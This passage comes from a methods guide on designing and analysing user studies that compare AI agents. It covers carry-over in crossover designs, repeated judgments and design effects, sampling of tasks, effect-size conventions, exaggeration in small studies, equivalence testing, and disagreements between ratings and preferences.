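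The Mainland–Gart test leaves out people with no preference, while Prescott's test keeps them as a middle category between choosing the first agent and choosing the second. *Preference, satisfaction and critical errors with Genuair and Breezhaler inhalers*, a trial in which patients tried two inhalers, used the Mainland–Gart test for its main analysis and Prescott's test as a check. The trial planned for at least 120 patients, to give it 90% power to detect a 65% preference. This is close to the 117 decisive choices that the planning formula gives.

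Some evidence suggests that Prescott's test suits small studies. The protocol for a Parkinson's disease trial, *Comparative evaluation of standardized imaging-guided contact selection for subthalamic deep brain stimulation*, compared four tests by simulation and found that Prescott's had the most power with fewer than 60 people. The sign test (another name for the binomial test) was more conservative.

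Neither test can fully undo a strong position bias. Suppose 30% of people choose whichever agent they tried last, and 60% of the others prefer B. With a balanced order, B's overall share is 57%, and a study would need about 400 people to detect the preference, compared with 196 if there were no bias. Balancing the order stops the bias from favouring either agent, but the choices of the biased 30% still give no information about which agent is better.

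### The study of 32 people and two robots

The hospital storeroom study by Hriscu and colleagues (September 2026) reports choices separately for each order of robots. Sixteen people worked with the persistent robot first and sixteen with the selective robot first.

| | Chose the first robot they tried | Chose the second | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent robot first | 6 | 8 | 2 |
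| Selective robot first | 7 | 8 | 1 |

The Mainland–Gart test compares 6 out of 14 with 7 out of 15 and gives a p-value of about 0.84. Prescott's test, which includes the three people without a preference, gives about 0.85.

Hriscu and colleagues predicted that people would prefer the selective robot but found no significant difference. The study can't show that the robots are equally popular. The persistent robot got 14 of the 29 decisive choices, which is compatible with a true share from about 31% to 66%. With 29 decisive answers, their one-sided binomial test required at least 20 people to choose the selective robot for a significant result, so it had 80% power only if about 74% of the population preferred that robot.

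The same caution applies to their conclusion that order had a negligible effect. Of the 29 people with a preference, 16 chose the second robot, which is compatible with a true share between 38% and 72%. The ratings do not rule out an order effect either. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating of the robots' intrusiveness was 2.24 after the first session and 2.55 after the second. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to 0.7 points for this increase.

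Order is nevertheless unlikely to explain the study's clearest result. People rated the persistent robot at 2.88 for intrusiveness and the selective one at 1.91, a difference of nearly one point with a p-value below 0.0001. The two order groups were the same size, so a constant order effect cancels. For carry-over to explain the whole difference, its effects in the two orders would have to differ by almost two points.

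### What to do about carry-over

The safest way to avoid carry-over is to compare only the ratings each person gave before seeing the second model. In the running example, thirty people rated A first and thirty rated B first. The team can compare these two sets of first ratings with an independent-groups t-test, as in a between-subjects study.

Comparing only first ratings greatly reduces power. With a true difference of 0.3 points, a comparison of first ratings from sixty people would be significant about 16% of the time, compared with 48% for the paired test. As an earlier section showed, reaching 80% power would take about 500 people instead of 128. This fallback also works only for ratings, not for choices.

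Testing for carry-over first, and using the fallback only if the test finds some, produces too many false positives. The statistician Peter Freeman exposed the flaws of this two-stage procedure in 1989, and Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, argues against it and complains that researchers still use it. Penn State's *15.2*, a page from a course on clinical trials, explains that part of the problem is the close correlation between the test for carry-over and the comparison of first encounters.

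In the running example, the test for carry-over adds up each person's two ratings and compares the totals between the two order groups. If the people who tried A first happen to be generous raters, both their totals and their first ratings, which are all of A, will be high, and the high totals will look like carry-over. When a person's two ratings correlate at 0.5, the group difference in totals correlates at 0.87 with the group difference in first ratings. The procedure therefore tends to switch to first ratings in the studies where those ratings are misleading.

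The test for carry-over also has low power because it compares different people. With sixty people, it would detect the 0.4-point carry-over in the table only about 11% of the time, so a non-significant result is very little evidence that carry-over is absent.

A better approach is to decide in advance whether carry-over is likely to be large enough to matter. *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial* (1986) calculated how much carry-over would make it better to compare separate groups, and concluded that in many situations this amount was substantial and unlikely to occur. In the running example, the two agents' effects on each other's ratings would have to differ by more than 0.54 points, almost twice the difference between the agents, for first encounters alone to give a more accurate estimate on average. This threshold falls as the sample grows, because a larger sample reduces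 random error but not the bias from carry-over. With 600 people it would be 0.17 points, and a difference of that size is quite plausible.

Another option is to estimate carry-over in the same model as the difference between the agents. Sparrow and colleagues tested this by simulating trials with 32 patients, 16 in each order, who were also measured before either treatment. The true treatment effect was 2.0 and the carry-over was 1.0. When all correlations between measurements were equal, the results were as follows.

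| | Average estimate | Variance of the estimate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-adjusted t-test, with carry-over | 1.5 | 0.42 | 61% |
| Model with a carry-over term, with carry-over | 2.0 | 1.27 | 43% |
| Order-adjusted t-test, no carry-over | 2.0 | 0.42 | 84% |
| Model with a carry-over term, no carry-over | 2.0 | 1.27 | 43% |

The model removed the bias but tripled the variance, and it had less power even when carry-over was present. The loss was much smaller when the initial measurement closely predicted the next one. Sparrow and colleagues recommend the model despite this loss, in a version that lets the correlations differ, because they prioritize an unbiased estimate.

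Most user studies have no initial measurement, and without one this model does no better than comparing first encounters. A team could get this measurement by having every participant talk to and rate the same practice agent at the start. If those ratings correlated at 0.5 with the later ones, adjusting for them would remove about a quarter of the variance from the comparison of first encounters. The practice conversation would also reduce the effects of learning to use this kind of system.

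For the running example, the order-adjusted test on both ratings is a reasonable main analysis. The team can also report the difference between first ratings, with a confidence interval, as long as it doesn't choose between the two analyses after seeing the results.

### Why 300 choices can be worth 136

In many studies, each person makes several judgments. Suppose each of the sixty people chooses between A and B on five requests. The team then has 300 choices, but someone who likes B's manner will probably choose B more than once, so the team learns less from a person's fifth choice than from a new person's first.

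The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how similar one person's choices are. It is 0 if a person's choices are no more alike than those of different people, and 1 if everyone always makes the same choice. The design effect shows how much the similarity increases the variance of the overall share when each person makes m choices:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With five choices per person and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 300 choices therefore give about as much information as 300/2.2, or 136, independent ones. An ICC of 0.3 would arise if people's individual probabilities of choosing B had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points.

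If the team treated the 300 choices as independent, its test would give a significant result about 19% of the time, instead of 5%, when neither agent is more popular overall. For example, if 180 of the 300 choices were for B, the p-value would appear to be about 0.0005, but it would be about 0.02 after allowing for the design effect.

Extra choices from the same people are still useful, up to a point.

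| Choices per person | Total choices from 60 people | Equivalent independent choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 120 | 92 |
| 5 | 300 | 136 |
| 10 | 600 | 162 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 179 |

Sixty people can provide the equivalent of at most 60/0.3 = 200 independent choices, however many choices each person makes. The team needs the equivalent of 196 independent choices to detect a 60% preference with 80% power, which it could get from 87 people who each make five choices. Lee's estimates of required votes are also for independent votes, so a team that collects several votes per person should multiply those estimates by the design effect.

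Even a low ICC matters when each person makes many judgments. In an annotation project with 50 judgments per person and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45.

The simplest correct analysis is to calculate the share of each person's five choices that went to B, then use a one-sample t-test to check whether the sixty shares average one half. This works for any ICC, so the team doesn't have to estimate it. A mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between people, is more flexible when people make different numbers of choices.

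### Tasks are a sample too

If all sixty people use the same five requests, the result may depend on those requests, and averaging each person's choices doesn't fix this. For example, Agent B might be better at planning trips and worse at explaining tax rules, so a study where four of the five requests are about travel would favour it.

In the psychology of language, Coleman raised this problem in 1964, and Herbert Clark's 1973 paper on the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" made it well known. An experiment that compares two kinds of word uses only a sample of each kind. If the statistical test allows for variation between people but not between words, a difference caused by the particular words chosen can look like a general difference between the two kinds. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases,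 false positives were at least ten times as common as they should have been.

Judd and colleagues give the formulas for many designs. When every person does every task with both agents, their result amounts to:

variance of the mean difference = V_people/p + V_tasks/q + V_residual/(p × q)

Here p is the number of people and q is the number of tasks. V_people is the variance of B's advantage across people, V_tasks is its variance across tasks, and V_residual is the remaining variance, including differences in how people react to particular tasks.

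Suppose the variance of 1.44 in the running example's rating differences consists of 0.36 from people, 0.09 from tasks and 0.99 from the residual. A task variance of 0.09 means that B's advantage has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across tasks. Since the average advantage is also 0.3 points, B would be worse than A on about one task in six. The table shows the standard error of the mean difference.

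| | 4 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 0.181 | 0.106 |
| 600 people | 0.153 | 0.072 |
| Unlimited people | 0.150 | 0.067 |

With 60 people and four tasks, the standard error is 0.181. Recruiting 540 more people reduces it to 0.153, and adding 16 tasks instead reduces it to 0.106. Adding people reduces the first and third terms of the formula but not V_tasks/q, so with four tasks the standard error can't fall below 0.15. Even with unlimited people, a four-task test that generalises to other tasks would have only about 29% power to detect a difference of 0.3 points.

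Judd and colleagues observe that many researchers assume a study with enough participants will always have enough power. They cite a review of one area of psychology in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets (their term for the things people respond to).

Using more tasks would help, but few participants would want to do twenty tasks with two chatbots. Judd and colleagues point out that a study can include more tasks without giving anyone more work if different people do different tasks. If 30 people each do 15 tasks, the study uses 15 tasks when everyone shares the same set, 45 when three groups have separate sets, and 450 when each person has their own. Judd and colleagues also show that giving each person separate tasks always provides more power than having everyone share the same ones, if the rest of the design stays the same.

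When sixty people each bring a different request, the study samples tasks as widely as it samples people, so the ordinary paired t-test already includes both kinds of variation. However, researchers have less control over the tasks, and some requests will be too easy to reveal a difference between the agents. Each person also needs a similar but different request for each agent, because asking the second agent a question that the first has already answered would create carry-over.

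At the other extreme, if everyone does the same single task, the data can't show how much the result would vary across tasks. The paired t-test is still valid, but only for that task. Hriscu and colleagues used two patients with different medical details, which is little better as a sample of hospital work. Repeating a study with new people but the same tasks doesn't solve the problem. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that replications use a new, and often larger, sample of stimuli.

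Some teams don't need to generalise to other tasks. If an agent will only book, change or cancel appointments, a study with those three tasks covers everything it will do. R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* similarly notes that the problem doesn't arise in every study and that the correct approach is sometimes debatable.

### How large studies of generated text have been

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues examined ratings of computer-generated text in papers from EMNLP 2019, a language technology conference. Across 41 papers, they found 117 comparisons between a new model and the best existing one. In 69% of experiments, people rated 100 or fewer items, and in 57% each item received three ratings. The papers did not report the number of ratings per item for 34% of experiments or the total number of raters for 28%.

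Card and colleagues then estimated the power of such studies by simulation. They fitted mixed-effects models to several large data sets to estimate how much ratings varied between people and between items, and simulated new experiments with similar variation. At the higher level of variation, which was typical of most of the data sets, three raters and 100 items gave less than 80% power unless the language models differed by at least 0.2 of the scale's range.

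A difference of 0.2 of the range is 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 7, four times the 0.3-point difference in the running example. Card and colleagues also examined a difference of 0.05 of the range, which equals 0.3 points on this scale. Even with the lower level of variation, detecting it with 100 items took ten or more ratings per item. These figures show that a common design was far from able to detect small differences, partly because it used so few raters. They don't transfer directly to a user study, because the raters read short texts and the data sets were a convenience sample.

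The survey describes practice in 2019, and later work suggests that researchers still plan human evaluations poorly. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) wrote in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* that human evaluations had high variance and, because of poor documentation, rarely produced replicable results. More recently, researchers have also used human ratings to check automated judges. Kim (2026) reports in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that researchers don't typically justify how many ratings they collect for this purpose and have no widely adopted method for choosing the number. Kim's report is an expert's summary, whereas Card and colleagues counted papers.

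Kim proposes sample-size formulas to fill the gap, but they treat only the items as a sample. If a few experts provide all the human ratings, the formulas don't account for how differently other experts might have rated the same items.

### One version of each agent

Even with many people and many tasks, most user studies compare one version of each agent. Hriscu and colleagues used one physical robot and one language model, Qwen-2.5 7B, with two sets of rules for when the robot should intervene. Their results apply most directly to those two systems. They also draw conclusions about continuous and selective intervention in general, but people might like a selective robot much more or much less if it had different rules, a more capable model or a different voice.

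Variation between versions of an agent reduces precision in the same way as variation between tasks. Suppose a team wants to know whether friendly agents get higher ratings than curt ones, and different versions of the same style have average ratings with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. A comparison of one friendly agent with one curt agent then has an additional error with a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2, or 0.28 points, which is almost as large as the difference in the running example. Recruiting more people or adding tasks does not reduce this error. Building five versions of each style would reduce its standard deviation to 0.13 points.

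A team that only has to decide whether to replace A with B doesn't need several versions, because it is testing the ones it would deploy. It should record the exact model, instructions and settings, and keep them fixed during the study. If the supplier updates the model halfway through, later participants will have judged a different agent.

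## What a small standardised effect size can show

The standardised difference between agents A and B is 0.25, which most papers would call small. By a convention in psychology, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A "small" difference may still justify replacing an agent, or it may be too small for anyone to notice.

### Where the labels come from

Many researchers don't know what effect size to assume when they plan a study, so *A Power Primer* (Jacob Cohen, 1992) offers small, medium and large values for each common statistical test. A medium effect is meant to be "visible to the naked eye of a careful observer". A small one is noticeably smaller but not trivial, and a large one is as far above medium as small is below it. Cohen chose the values subjectively and had not changed them since 1977. Later surveys found that a medium effect was close to the average in various fields.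 The labels therefore roughly indicate how a result compares with others in behavioural science, but they don't reflect the consequences of a difference or what anyone would do about it.

Cohen set the values of 0.2 (small), 0.5 (medium) and 0.8 (large) for comparisons of two separate groups, and the closest equivalent in a paired study is d_av. Applying the labels to d_z instead can change which one an effect gets. If the two sets of ratings in the running example had correlated at 0.875 instead of 0.5, d_z would be 0.5 while d_av stayed at 0.25. The 0.3-point difference would then be "medium" by d_z and "small" by d_av.

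Cohen also labelled preference shares, calling 55% small, 65% medium and 75% large. B's 60% is halfway between small and medium, although its d of 0.25 is only just above small.

### From an effect size to a preference share

A standardised difference is easier to judge as a share of people. The table converts d_z to that share and to a gap in Elo points, the chess rating units that Arena and similar leaderboards use.

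| Share who prefer B | Odds | d_z | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.22 to 1 | 0.13 | 35 |
| 60% | 1.50 to 1 | 0.25 | 70 |
| 65% | 1.86 to 1 | 0.39 | 108 |
| 70% | 2.33 to 1 | 0.52 | 147 |

The d_z column comes from Thurstone's model, in which the share is Φ(d_z). The model assumes that differences between people's ratings follow a bell curve, that each person always chooses the agent they would rate higher, and that nobody abstains. If the choice added noise with the same variance as the rating differences, a d_z of 0.25 would correspond to a share of 57% instead of 60%. If the differences are skewed, the conversion can fail completely. In an earlier example, 45 people rated B one point higher and 15 rated it three points lower, so d_z was zero although three quarters preferred B.

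The Elo column needs fewer assumptions because it only expresses the share in other units:

Elo gap = 400 × log₁₀(share for B / share for A)

The table has no column for d_av because converting it to a preference share requires the correlation between the two sets of ratings. For example, if the same people had tried both the friendly and the curt embassy chatbot, the effect size of 0.36 would correspond to a 64% preference for the friendly one at a correlation of 0.5 and 72% at 0.8. The study can't show which correlation is closer to the truth, because each person tried only one version.

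Sun and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 led the runner-up, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 133.1 points on DSArena, the data-analysis leaderboard. That gap corresponds to odds of about 2.15 to 1, or a predicted 68% of users preferring Claude Opus 5 in a direct comparison. The equivalent d_z is 0.47, just short of medium. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 72.5 to 195.6 points, which corresponds to 60% to 76% of users preferring Claude Opus 5.

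Most of the evidence for this gap is indirect. The 2,038 votes covered 66 pairings of models, or about 31 per pairing, so the estimate depends heavily on how the two leaders did against the other ten models. The interval is also probably too narrow, because Sun and colleagues resampled individual votes as if they were independent, although users cast 2.6 votes each on average.

### Detecting a difference and deciding whether it matters

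A significance test can show that a difference probably exists, and a confidence interval shows how large it might be. Whether the difference matters depends on its consequences, and judging those requires information from outside the test.

With 10,000 independent votes, a study has 80% power to detect a preference share of 51.4%. This share corresponds to a gap of about 10 Elo points, or 0.04 points on the rating scale in the running example. The p-value could be very small even though 486 of every 1,000 people preferred A. If the agents cost the same, a team might as well pick B, but paying much extra for it would be hard to justify.

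A larger difference doesn't necessarily mean that the preferred reports are more useful either. The 68% share on DSArena reflects everything users liked about the reports, whether or not it made them more useful. When Sun and colleagues looked only at votes for which users gave accuracy as a reason, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first. They also had three language models judge 500 of the comparisons. In 37 of these, the automated judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in only 15 of the 37. The sample is small, and the judges could have been wrong about which report was more correct. Still, a company that needs reliable analyses would want to check accuracy directly before acting on a preference of this size.

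The models also differed in speed, with GPT-5.6 Sol taking a median of 10.7 minutes per analysis and Claude Opus 5 taking 14.1. Votes on finished analyses may understate how much waiting matters to users. When users cancelled an unfinished analysis after the competing one was ready, about four in five did so within ten minutes.

### Why small studies exaggerate

In a small study, only a large observed effect is statistically significant. With 20 people, a paired t-test is significant at the 0.05 level when t is above 2.09, which requires an observed d_z of at least 2.09/√20 = 0.47. If the true d_z is 0.25, any significant result in B's favour is therefore at least 1.87 times the true effect. The average overstatement is larger, because many significant results are well above the minimum. The table assumes a true d_z of 0.25.

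| People | Power | Smallest significant d_z | Average significant d_z | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 0.47 | 0.62 | 2.5 times |
| 60 | 48% | 0.26 | 0.36 | 1.5 times |
| 128 | 80% | 0.17 | 0.28 | 1.1 times |

The average estimated effect across all studies, significant or not, would be about right, but selecting only the significant ones exaggerates it. Journals often do this, and so does a team that tests ten versions of an agent and announces the one that worked.

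Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error. They call the chance that a significant result has the wrong sign the Type S (sign) error rate. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12 and sign errors almost never happen. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and sign errors become a problem when it falls below about 10%.

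Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 people by Kanazawa, which reported that 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). But earlier research had found that most influences on the sex ratio shift it by about one percentage point or less, and Gelman and Carlin expected any effect of attractiveness to be smaller still. Even if the true difference were a full point, a study this size would produce a statistically significant result only 6% of the time. Those significant results would overstate the difference eightfold on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

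The calculation needs a plausible true effect from outside the study, because the observed effect is the number in doubt. Suppose the team's earlier updates had typically changed ratings by about 0.1 points. If B's true advantage were also 0.1, a study of sixty people would have about 10% power. Its significant results would overstate the size of the effect nearly fourfold on average, and about one in twenty of them would favour A.

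*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* disputes that these calculations are useful for designing studies or interpreting results, though it accepts them for teaching and for discussing studies that didn't follow good practice. When an effect of exactly zero is implausible, it recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of worrying about the sign. To address exaggerated effect sizes, it prefers estimates that correct for the selection of significant results, or the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that could be significant. For a paired study with 20 people, the critical effect size is the 0.47 in the table.

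*The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* suggests calculating the critical effect size when designing a study and asking whether an effect that large is plausible. The team can do this without guessing the true effect. With 20 people, and assuming the usual spread of differences, B would have to come out about 0.56 points ahead to reach significance. The exaggeration ratio is still useful for a reader who has a reasonable idea of the true effect and wants to know how far to discount a published one.

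### Setting the smallest effect of interest

A team can sometimes base its smallest effect of interest on costs. If B costs more to run than A, the team can work out how many extra subscriptions would cover the difference, and then estimate how large an improvement in ratings would bring in that many.

If the aim is to give people a better experience, the team can instead ask how large a difference must be for people to notice it. Anvari and Lakens, in *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, adapted a method from health research, where patients say whether they feel better or worse than before. They had 775 Dutch students and British online participants rate their mood on 20 emotion words, from 1 to 5, and again two or five days later. The second time, participants also said whether their positive emotions were much less positive than before, a little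 less, the same, a little more or much more, and answered a similar question about their negative emotions.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract each person's first score from their second.
2. Group people by their answer to the question about change.
3. Average the differences in each group.
4. Subtract the average for people who answered "the same" from the average for people who answered "a little more" or "a little less".

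The last step was necessary because even people who reported no change had slightly lower scores the second time. After this correction, positive-emotion scores had risen by 0.26 points among people who felt a little more positive and fallen by 0.39 among those who felt a little less positive. For negative emotions, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.21. A change that people described as "a little" therefore corresponded to roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points on this five-point scale.

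These results also show how poorly the conventional labels match people's experience. Before the correction, the scores of people who felt "a little less positive" had fallen by 0.58 points, which gives a d_z of 0.99 and a d_av of 0.82, both conventionally large. The d_z for people who felt "a little more positive" was only 0.15.

A team comparing two agents can use a graded preference question in the same way. After rating both agents, people say whether B was much worse than A, a little worse, about the same, a little better or much better. Suppose that in an earlier study of similar agents, people who answered "a little better" rated B 0.6 points higher on average, and people who answered "about the same" rated it 0.1 points higher. The difference of 0.5 points is an estimate of how large a difference people notice. The range of 0.2 to 0.4 points for mood on a scale from 1 to 5 is proportionally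 the same as 0.3 to 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but there is no particular reason to expect the same result for chatbots.

An estimate like this needs a lot of data. Anvari and Lakens aimed for 500 people in the "little change" groups alone, to get a confidence interval 0.25 points wide. Answers to their question about change correlated with the change in scores at 0.47 for positive emotions and 0.42 for negative ones, below the minimum of 0.5 that some health researchers recommend. They advise other researchers to repeat the procedure with their own measure and population instead of using these numbers.

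The smallest difference one person would notice is also an imperfect threshold for judging an average difference. An average difference of 0.3 points could mean that 30% of users gain a full point, which they would notice, and the rest gain nothing. Even a difference that people notice may not be worth paying for.

Despite these difficulties, setting a smallest effect of interest seems feasible. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) gave 57 memory researchers a practical procedure for doing so, and most of them managed it.

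### Testing whether a difference is too small to matter

To get evidence that two agents are about equally good, the team can use an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the smallest effect of interest, in either direction, whereas the null hypothesis of an ordinary t-test is that there is no difference. If the equivalence test rejects its null hypothesis, the team can conclude that any difference is too small to matter.

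*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of Lakens's online textbook, explains that researchers turned to equivalence tests when attempts to replicate earlier findings produced null results. One well-known case involved experiments by Daryl Bem in which participants had apparently predicted the future. Sceptics wanted to show that an effect was absent or negligible, not merely that they had failed to find it.

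The test for the running example uses two one-sided t-tests with bounds of ±0.5 points. The mean difference is 0.3 and the standard error is 0.155.

- Against the lower bound, t = (0.3 + 0.5)/0.155 = 5.16, and p is far below 0.001. B is not worse than A by 0.5 points or more.
- Against the upper bound, t = (0.3 − 0.5)/0.155 = −1.29, and p is 0.10. B could still be better by 0.5 points or more.

Equivalence requires both p-values to be below 0.05, so the test does not show equivalence. The 90% confidence interval gives the same result, since it runs from 0.04 to 0.56 points and extends past the upper bound. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on one side. The ordinary t-test gave a p-value of 0.06, so the study has shown neither a difference nor equivalence.

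The next table compares this result with three others the team might have found, all with a standard deviation of 1.2 points for the differences.

| Mean difference | People | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 60 | −0.01 to 0.61 | 0.04 to 0.56 | Neither a difference nor equivalence |
| 0.05 | 60 | −0.26 to 0.36 | −0.21 to 0.31 | No clear difference, and any difference is below 0.5 |
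| 0.30 | 240 | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.17 to 0.43 | B is better, but by less than 0.5 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 0.49 to 1.11 | 0.54 to 1.06 | B is better by more than 0.5 |

In the third row, the difference is statistically significant but too small to matter by the team's own standard. The fourth row shows a minimum-effect test, which is used to check whether a difference is larger than the smallest effect of interest, not just larger than zero. A team can plan its sample for either kind of test, and *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* describes how to do this with simulations and confidence intervals.

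The conclusion depends heavily on the bounds, and ±0.5 is rather generous. A difference of 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 1.2 is a d_z of 0.42, which the formula converts to a preference share of 66%. Few teams would call the agents equivalent if two thirds of users preferred one of them. If the team considers a 55% share worth acting on, the bounds should be about ±0.15 points. It would need about 550 people for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the agents are truly equal, compared with about 50 people for bounds of ±0.5. If users chose between the agents instead of rating them, the team would need about 860 people to show that the share is between 45% and 55%.

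### Null results in the embassy chatbot study

The 95% confidence interval for the friendly chatbot's six-point lead in satisfaction runs from 2.3 to 9.7 points, or from 0.14 to 0.59 as a standardised effect size. Before the study, Derner and colleagues noted that similar experiments usually found effects between 0.25 and 0.40. If the true effect were 0.25, a study of this size would have about 60% power, and statistically significant results from it would overstate the effect by about 30% on average. This calls for mild caution about the size of the lead but doesn't cast doubt on its direction.

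Participants also rated whether the conversation felt natural, whether the chatbot helped with the task and whether they would rather have asked a human, each on a scale from 1 to 7. None of these ratings differed significantly.

| | Friendly | Curt | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt natural | 5.12 | 4.92 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Helped with the task | 6.16 | 5.98 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Would rather ask a human | 3.79 | 3.94 | −0.15 | 0.43 |

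All three differences slightly favour the friendly version. The paper gives no standard deviations for these questions, but 1.5 points is a reasonable guess. The 90% confidence interval for naturalness would then run from about −0.08 to 0.48. All three questions would pass an equivalence test with bounds of ±0.5, naturalness only narrowly, and none would pass with bounds of ±0.3. These bounds were not part of the original plan, so this is only an illustration. It suggests that the study ruled out large effects of style on these impressions but not small ones. For helpfulness, averages of around 6 out of 7 may also have left little room for a difference to appear.

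Derner and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect of style on satisfaction depended on gender, but the data are much less informative on this question. The friendly version's estimated advantage was 6.8 points among women and 3.9 among men. The 95% interval for the difference runs from an advantage 10.1 points larger among women to one 4.3 points larger among men, so it includes gaps larger than the overall effect of style. A comparison of two differences has about twice the standard error of a single difference. The study had 80% power only for a gap of about 10 points, and detecting one of 6 points would have taken about 900 people instead of 312. The researchers therefore treat the gender pattern as something to investigate, not as a finding, and warn against using it to justify giving women a friendly chatbot and men a curt one.

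The effect on users' behaviour is easier to interpret than any of the ratings. About 76% of people with the friendly chatbot found the embassy, compared with 62% of those with the curt one. That is roughly one extra success for every seven users, although the interval of 4 to 24 percentage points allows anything from one in 25 to one in four. A difference like this would matter to a real navigation service, however the effect on satisfaction scores was labelled. But people who followed written instructions without a chatbot did better than either group, which a comparison of only the two chatbots would not have shown.

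### Small effects across many users

Some psychologists argue that their field dismisses small effects too readily. Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, summarise the case that Funder and Ozer made in 2019 and that Götz and colleagues later extended. A small effect can accumulate when it is repeated, or have a large total when it reaches millions of people. Mass-media campaigns against smoking, for example, have small effects by the usual standards, but a large number of people stopped smoking. Effects can also spread from person to person. In an experiment with 61 million Facebook users, messages about voting influenced recipients and some of their close friends.

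The argument applies well to AI agents, since some have millions of daily users. If 60% of a million users prefer B to A, those who prefer B outnumber those who prefer A by 200,000. Even at 51%, the difference is 20,000.

Anvari and colleagues agree that researchers shouldn't dismiss an effect because of an arbitrary label, but they object to assuming that every small effect will grow. Of the 48 papers that had cited Götz and colleagues by February 2022, 31 did so to justify the importance of some effect, and none considered reasons why that effect might not matter. A small effect may not grow because people get used to a stimulus, resist it or return to their usual state. An effect can also fail to carry over to a new population. The United States offered poorer couples marriage programmes based on research with middle-class couples, and the results were positive at one site, null at six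 and negative at another. Anvari and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims that an effect matters to give a testable account of which mechanisms will strengthen it, which could weaken it, and why the strengthening ones will outweigh the others.

Habituation could shrink B's advantage as people keep using the chatbots. If the advantage is 0.3 points in the first conversation and halves with each one after that, the total will stay below 0.6 points however many conversations people have. If it stays at 0.3, the total will reach 30 points after a hundred conversations. The advantage could also grow, for example if B is better at tasks that people only attempt once they know it well. A study in which each person talks to each agent once can't distinguish these cases.

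Many costs grow with the number of users, so having many users does not by itself make a small improvement worthwhile. If B costs an extra cent per conversation, going from a thousand users to a million increases the total benefit and the total extra cost in the same proportion. A one-off cost, however, is spread over all users. Spending $100,000 to replace A with B comes to ten cents each for a million users and $100 each for a thousand, so a small improvement may be worth making for a popular agent but not for an obscure one.

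To support the claim that B's small advantage matters, the team would need to follow users for weeks and measure something with real consequences, such as whether they complete their tasks or keep using the agent. It could randomly assign new users to A or B and compare how many are still active after two months. This takes far more people than a rating study. Detecting a rise from 50% to 52% with 80% power requires about 9,800 people in each group. Most laboratories can't recruit that many, but a company whose agent already has a million users can do so routinely.

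## When ratings and preferences point to different agents

Suppose a hundred people try agents A and B. Sixty rate B one point higher than A, and forty rate A two points higher than B. If everyone chooses the agent they rated higher, B is preferred by 60 to 40. But A's mean rating is 0.2 points higher, because the forty people who prefer A favor it by a total of 80 points, while the sixty who prefer B favor it by a total of 60. This can happen even when everyone understands the questions and answers consistently, and a larger study wouldn't resolve the conflict. With a thousand people in the same proportions, A's lead in the ratings and B's majority in the choices would both be statistically significant.

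### Counting people and adding up points

A vote counts everyone equally, while a mean gives someone who sees a two-point difference twice the weight of someone who sees a one-point difference. The answer is B if the team wants to know which agent a randomly selected user would probably prefer, and A if it wants to know which agent would get the higher average rating if everyone had to use it.

A team that can offer both agents could let each person use their favourite. The average rating would then be 0.6 points higher than if everyone used A, and 0.8 points higher than if everyone used B.

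The two measures can also disagree by chance. If the agents are equally good, the rating differences follow a bell curve, and everyone chooses the agent they rated higher, the mean rating and the majority choice will favour different agents in about one study in five. The team should therefore check how strong the evidence is for each result before looking for an explanation. In the hundred-person example, p is 0.18 for the ratings and 0.06 for the choices, so neither lead is well established.

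People may also rate one agent higher on a single quality but choose the other, because a choice can reflect every quality that matters to them. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked 1,894 people what they would expect from a human stranger and from an AI chatbot if they described a recent emotional experience. People expected more emotional support from the human (d_z = 0.43). If nothing else had mattered to them, the conversion in the previous section implies that about 67% would have chosen the human, but about 68% chose the AI. They also expected the AI to be much less judgmental (d_z = 0.71), and both expectations predicted their choices.

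### Is one person's point worth another's?

A's lead of 0.2 points depends on treating a point from one person as equal to a point from another. This may be wrong even when everyone rates both agents, because some people use the ends of the scale more than others. Suppose A's forty supporters report differences twice as large as B's supporters would for the same experience. If we halve their two-point differences to match the scale B's supporters use, B leads by 0.2.

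Two ratings per person aren't enough to detect whether some people spread their scores more widely than others. Researchers could ask everyone to rate the same few reference conversations, ranging from terrible to excellent, and compare how widely each person's scores vary. Even then, someone whose scores vary more may have a habit of using extreme scores or may care more about quality.

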